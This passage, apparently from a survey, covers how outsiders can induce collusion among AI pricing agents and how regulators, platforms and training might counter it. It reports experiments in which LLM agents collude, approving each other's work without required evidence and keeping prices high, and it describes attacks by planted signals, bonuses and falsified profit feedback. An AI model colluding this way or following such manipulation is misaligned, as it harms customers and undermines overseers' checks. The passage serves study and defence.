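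Franklin and colleagues want policymakers to distinguish content that an agent merely misunderstands from content designed to manipulate it. The same jump in an index could fall into either category, so an investigator would need evidence from outside the market, such as the publisher's messages or records showing that it tested how pricing agents respond. Even with that evidence, the law may not settle who is liable. Franklin and colleagues consider it an open question how to divide responsibility for a compromised agent's financial crime between the agent's operator, the model's provider and the website's owner.

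## What makes the attack fail?

A regulator who can't find the outsider can still remove something the attack depends on. Scrambling a planted signal or outbidding the outsider's bonuses counters only one of the outsider's powers. Changes to the market or to the agents can counter several, though most of these changes also burden honest sellers.

### A seller that doesn't go along

Collina and colleagues study a market of *N* sellers with identical products and no costs. The cheapest seller makes every sale, and the highest possible price is 1. AI agents hold the price at 1 by threatening to punish price cuts. One seller then stops using its agent and sets prices by hand, while the other agents keep their original strategies. The paper models the seller's manual pricing as a no-regret strategy.

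If the agents punish a price cut by charging 0 forever, the market price falls to 0. But a milder threat can also sustain the collusion. Each agent earns 1/*N* per round by going along, so a threat to charge 1/*N* from then on is enough to make undercutting pointless. The independent seller then charges just below 1/*N*, and customers pay about that much.

More elaborate threats can keep the price somewhat higher, but there is a limit. Suppose the least profitable seller becomes independent. It earned at most 1/*N* from colluding, and it can't earn more by leaving, or the original strategies wouldn't have been an equilibrium. Since it has no regret, no fixed price *p* would have earned it more than 1/*N* either. Its rivals' lowest price can therefore exceed *p* in at most a share 1/(*Np*) of rounds. Adding this up over all prices from 0 to 1 gives an average market price of at most

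(1 + ln *N*)/*N*.

The limit is 0.85 with two sellers, 0.52 with five, 0.33 with ten and 0.06 with 100. Collina and colleagues prove that some threats reach this limit. They also show that, as the number of sellers grows, the price falls at the same rate if the independent seller comes from anywhere in the less profitable half of the market.

The result doesn't extend to the most profitable seller. In one equilibrium, that seller charges slightly less than 1 and makes every sale, while the other sellers' threats against one another keep their prices at 1. If the most profitable seller becomes independent, it has no reason to change its price. When *M* sellers become independent, however, the price is at most about *M*/*e*^(*M*−1), whoever they are and whatever the others do. This limit is 0.74 for two independent sellers, 0.41 for three and 0.09 for five.

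An attacker who wants to raise prices in a large market therefore has to reach almost every seller. In a market with two sellers, one independent seller guarantees little protection. The bound for one independent seller also assumes that the other agents don't adapt. If they know who has left and change their strategies in response, a price close to 1 can be an equilibrium again for any number of sellers. An LLM agent that watches its rivals might adapt in this way.

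The seller earns no more by leaving than by colluding, so it has no financial incentive to act independently. Collina and colleagues suggest that regulators audit less profitable sellers for regret instead of concentrating on the most profitable ones. A no-regret seller can break up collusion based on signals and threats, but only if the attacker can't steer it with bonuses or by falsifying the profit figures it receives.

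A regulator could also add a seller. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) tested this and two other measures on pairs of DeepSeek-V3.1 agents in the market that Calvano and colleagues used. The table shows average prices in the last 50 of 300 rounds for agents whose prompt stressed profitability. Each row covers seven runs.

| Measure | Average price | Competitive price | Runs above the competitive price |
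|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.73 | 1.47 | 7 of 7 |
| A warning in the prompt that someone is monitoring the market | 1.58 | 1.47 | 6 of 7 |
| A penalty that grows with overcharging | 1.51 | 1.47 | 3 of 7 |
| A third seller that picks prices at random around 1.47 | 1.33 | 1.38 | 0 of 7 |

The third seller had the largest effect, although it didn't try to undercut anyone. Ordinary competition explains some of the fall in prices, since the competitive price drops to 1.38 when a third seller joins. The agents' prices fell even lower, which Garra considers a possible sign of excessive pressure rather than a return to healthy competition. Adding a seller is also expensive, because someone has to run a real business that sells at those prices.

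### Making high prices unprofitable

Garra's penalty works like the attack on rewards, but in the opposite direction. A simulated regulator compares the average market price with the competitive and monopoly prices to set a probability of detection. It also keeps a running total of how much each seller has overcharged. Each round, it multiplies that total by the probability and deducts the result from the profit the agent sees. The agents don't know the formula, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they had noticed a regulator.

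The deduction averaged less than 5% of profit by the end, yet prices were only about 2% above the competitive level. Garra based the design on a model by Harrington (2005), in which fixed fines alone don't change the price a cartel eventually settles on, but damages that grow with the overcharge lower it. The regulator has to know the competitive price, so it faces the same uncertainty about sellers' costs as in a regret audit.

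An attacker who can pay the sellers could cancel out part of a penalty. In the pricing game, two sellers with a discount factor of 0.9 stop colluding if each is penalized more than 4 per round when both set High. If the penalty is 6, a bonus of 2 for each seller makes collusion stable again. The penalty still helps, because without it these sellers would collude even with no bonus.

A badly designed penalty could miss induced collusion entirely. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues (2024) in which Q-learning agents received a penalty whenever they priced above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty increased. But if a shared signal led all sellers to raise their prices by the same amount on the same day, none would exceed the average.

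A platform can make high prices unprofitable without fining anyone, because it decides which sellers customers see. *Platform Design When Sellers Use Pricing Algorithms* (Johnson, Rhodes and Wildenbeest, 2023) studies rules that give sellers more exposure when they cut prices. In the paper's theoretical model, such rules can help customers a great deal even if the sellers are infinitely patient and want to collude.

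The simplest rule displays only the cheapest seller. In Calvano and colleagues' market, this raises the discount factor two sellers need to collude from about 0.39 to 0.5, because even a tiny price cut now wins every sale. Agents with a discount factor of 0.95 can still collude. Simulations by Johnson and colleagues suggest that the platform may also have to consider past prices and treat sellers unequally, so that they can't take turns selling or split the profit. A seller that charges the same price as its rival may then get less exposure, which honest sellers could reasonably call unfair.

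Both versions also limit customers to one seller. In *Learning to Mitigate AI Collusion on Economic Platforms*, Brero, Lepore and colleagues (2022) let the platform learn a different rule, which hides every seller whose price is above a threshold. They tested it on two Q-learning sellers with five possible prices. The platform learned by trying thresholds and observing how much customers benefited once the sellers had adapted.

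Both sellers ended up charging 1.24, the lowest available price above their cost of 1, and the platform displayed them both. In Brero and colleagues' measure, the benefit to customers would be about 0.33 at the monopoly price and 0.72 at the competitive price. The learned rule brought it to about 0.94. Showing only one seller at 1.24 would have lowered it to about 0.77, because customers value having a choice. Since 1.24 is well below the competitive price of 1.47, the rule acts more like a price cap than a way of restoring competition.

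Caps can fail when costs rise. Brero and colleagues trained the platform with sellers whose cost was 1, then raised the cost to 1.38 or 1.67. A platform with a single fixed threshold hid both sellers, so customers could buy nothing. A threshold that changed with the sellers' current prices worked much better after training in which the sellers sometimes charged random prices. It admitted sellers with higher costs and still did much to prevent collusion when costs were low.

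A platform rule of this kind would block an attacker who uses signals, because a seller gains nothing from a coordinated price rise that makes its product disappear. An attacker who pays bonuses would have to replace the seller's entire profit. An attacker who falsifies the profit figures could still mislead the agents, but the agents' owners would soon notice the lack of sales.

The same control over what customers see can also keep prices high. If a platform hid every seller that set Low in the pricing game, Low would earn nothing and High would be the dominant action, even in a single round. Xu and colleagues found that a recommender designed to maximise revenue kept prices relatively high even when the sellers wanted to maximise sales and were willing to offer the lowest possible price.

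A platform may also weaken competition for ordinary commercial reasons. *Price Competition Under Platform-Mediated Search* (2024) shows in a theoretical model that displaying sellers' average ratings softens price competition and raises revenue for both the sellers and the platform. The platform also earns more by ranking sellers by rating than by price. Customers may find ratings useful, so a regulator couldn't treat their use as evidence of an attack. Relying on platforms to prevent collusion therefore makes sense only if someone checks which behavior their rules reward.

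### After the attacker stops

Stopping the attacker may not end the collusion. In Cahyono's experiment, LLM agents approved each other's work without the required evidence, and they often continued after the reward stopped. Cahyono also tested other ways of ending the collusion, and the table shows how often both agents still approved each other's work.

| Change after collusion had formed | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite |
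|---|---|---|---|
| None (the reward continues) | 83% | 100% | 100% |
| Unexplained 10-point penalty for each improper approval | 66% | 100% | 98% |
| The same penalty with a message naming the violation | 19% | 82% | 86% |
| Reward stops, private reflections deleted | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reward stops, past messages deleted | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Reward stops, all memory wiped | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The unexplained penalty had little effect here, whereas Garra's worked well. The tasks differ, but Garra's agents also faced the penalty from the start. It may be easier to use a penalty to prevent collusion than to end it.

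Replacing one agent wasn't a reliable remedy either. When Cahyono replaced one member of a pair after the reward had stopped, the newcomer never approved work improperly, but the remaining agent still did in 56% to 99% of its verdicts, depending on the model. If the reward continued, collusion often returned. With Gemini, it formed again within five episodes in 13 of 15 runs, compared with 4 of 15 when both agents were new. Collusion also returned in 69 of 90 runs in which the newcomer ran on a different model.

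Sellers that needed only a signal to start colluding resemble the pairs whose reward continued, because charging High is still profitable after the attacker withdraws. If one shop replaces its agent, the new agent might therefore learn from the remaining agents to charge high prices.

Unlike a complete wipe, deleting one part of the memory usually didn't end the collusion. In a small follow-up with five GPT-6-Luna pairs, Cahyono let the agents remember only the last five episodes. Collusion faded after the reward stopped and disappeared once almost all the rewarded episodes had dropped out of memory. Pricing agents with a limited history might similarly forget an attack, unless they keep what they learned from it in their notes.

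A complete reset also deletes what an agent has learned about its customers, and it does not guarantee lower prices, because new agents may not compete. In Cahyono's pilot of a pricing game, new agents opened above the monopoly price, so replacing the agents raised prices. An owner should test how a new agent behaves in the same market before relying on a reset.

Removing the cause was the most dependable remedy that left the agents' memories intact. Cahyono lifted the message limit that had made the rule impossible to follow, then planted faulty work. Colluding agents approved it in only 2 of 135 cases across the three models. In a pricing market, the equivalent would be to change whatever makes High profitable, such as a lack of competitors, which is much harder than lifting a message limit.

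### Training agents to resist

In *PROVE*, Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026) trained agents not to collude in the same kind of work-checking game. Their analysis explains why ordinary rewards encourage collusion there. An agent earns 10 points for a correct verdict on the other's work. Because the work is correct about 87% of the time, approving it without evidence earns 8.7 points on average, while rejecting it earns 1.3. They calculate that, with a training reward of +1 for a correct verdict and −1 for a wrong one, the extra penalty for approving bad work would have to exceed about 11 for rejecting to score better than approving. The required penalty grows as the agents become more competent.

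PROVE rewards agents for following the evidence instead. If the complete record of the other agent's work has arrived, a correct verdict earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns −1. If it hasn't arrived, rejecting the work earns 0 and approving it earns −1, whether or not the work is correct. PROVE also rewards agents for doing their own tasks well, because training only their verdicts made them worse at those tasks.

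Luo and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on 192 interactions of six episodes each. In ten-episode tests on new sequences of tasks, collusion fell from 65.0% to 1.0% of episodes. The agents still solved about 87% of their tasks, and when the complete record arrived, they approved work as readily as before. The trained model colluded less often than any of the ten untrained models in the comparison, including Claude Opus 4.6, which colluded in 82% of episodes.

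The training carried over to some changes in the game:

| Test | Collusion before training | Collusion after training |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded rule | 51.7% | 0% |
| Message limit halved | 40.0% | 0% |
| Message limit doubled | 51.7% | 1.7% |
| One trained agent paired with an untrained one | 65.0% | 8.5% |

The last result is encouraging for a market in which sellers choose their own agents, since a trained agent mostly resisted a partner that colluded. It also resisted misleading feedback. The game's feedback still marked rejecting unverified work as a mistake, and trained agents received this feedback more than three times as often as untrained ones. An attacker who falsifies profits also relies on agents trusting feedback over the rules they were given.

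Pricing is a harder problem, however. Luo and colleagues could check automatically whether the required record had arrived, and they acknowledge that PROVE doesn't suit rules where assessing the evidence takes judgement. No comparable check shows whether a price is competitive, because that depends on costs, demand and what rivals would do. In a simulated market where the designer knows these, regret could perhaps serve as the training reward, but Luo and colleagues didn't test this. All their tests used pairs of agents exchanging messages in one game.

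### Measures designed for human cartels

Idowu and colleagues collected measures that authorities use against human cartels and considered how to adapt them to AI agents. Most of these measures apply to a cartel's members. A platform can reduce an agent's rewards, restrict its tools or exclude it from the market, but an outsider may have no agent on the platform to penalize. Sanctions on agents are also easy to evade. Idowu and colleagues point out that a developer could change a banned model slightly and present it as new.

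Some sanctions would still weaken the attack without reaching the attacker. Idowu and colleagues suggest limiting how far ahead an agent that has colluded can plan, which has the same effect as lowering its discount factor. If that factor fell below 0.5, a signal alone would no longer keep both prices at High in the pricing game, and the attacker would have to pay. An agent that can't plan ahead may also manage its stock badly, which is a harsh penalty for its owner if the agent had merely been misled.

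The threat of a large fine would give owners who profit from collusion a reason to look for an outsider inducing it. The European Commission fined members of the truck cartel €2.93 billion in 2016. But Idowu and colleagues warn that sanctions can be arbitrary or unfair when nobody can tell which agent caused the collusion, and that strict sanctions can discourage useful cooperation.

Formal declarations would do little to stop the attack. Bidders for public contracts may have to certify that they haven't consulted their competitors, but shops whose agents followed a planted signal could truthfully certify the same. If the declaration also covered payments from third parties, shops would at least have to disclose an attacker's bonus.

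Leniency programmes, like the one that spared MAN a fine, could expose an attacker who offered payments, because an owner could report the offer. They wouldn't help against a planted signal that no owner has noticed. Idowu and colleagues also propose leniency for the agents themselves. The first agent to abandon a detected collusive pattern and hand over its logs would avoid punishment and might receive a reward.

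The reward might have to be large. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent in the pricing game would need a reward of more than 40 to undercut its rival and accept a permanent price war. That is more than it earns from four rounds of collusion. If agents could claim the reward repeatedly, they would have a reason to start colluding again.

Regulators can interfere with the attacker's signal directly by restricting what companies may publish. Idowu and colleagues describe a case in which the European Commission made container shipping companies stop announcing future price rises that they weren't bound to carry out. A regulator could similarly delay or restrict an index that pricing agents use as a signal, but honest sellers would lose a source of information about demand. The attacker could also switch to another index.

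Whistleblowing can expose the outsider more directly. A 2019 EU directive requires member states to protect people who report breaches of EU law, and some US schemes pay informants a share of the fines. An employee of the company that publishes the index might know that someone had manipulated it, even if none of the shops did. But if anyone can claim a reward for exposing collusion, an attacker could induce it and then report the shops.
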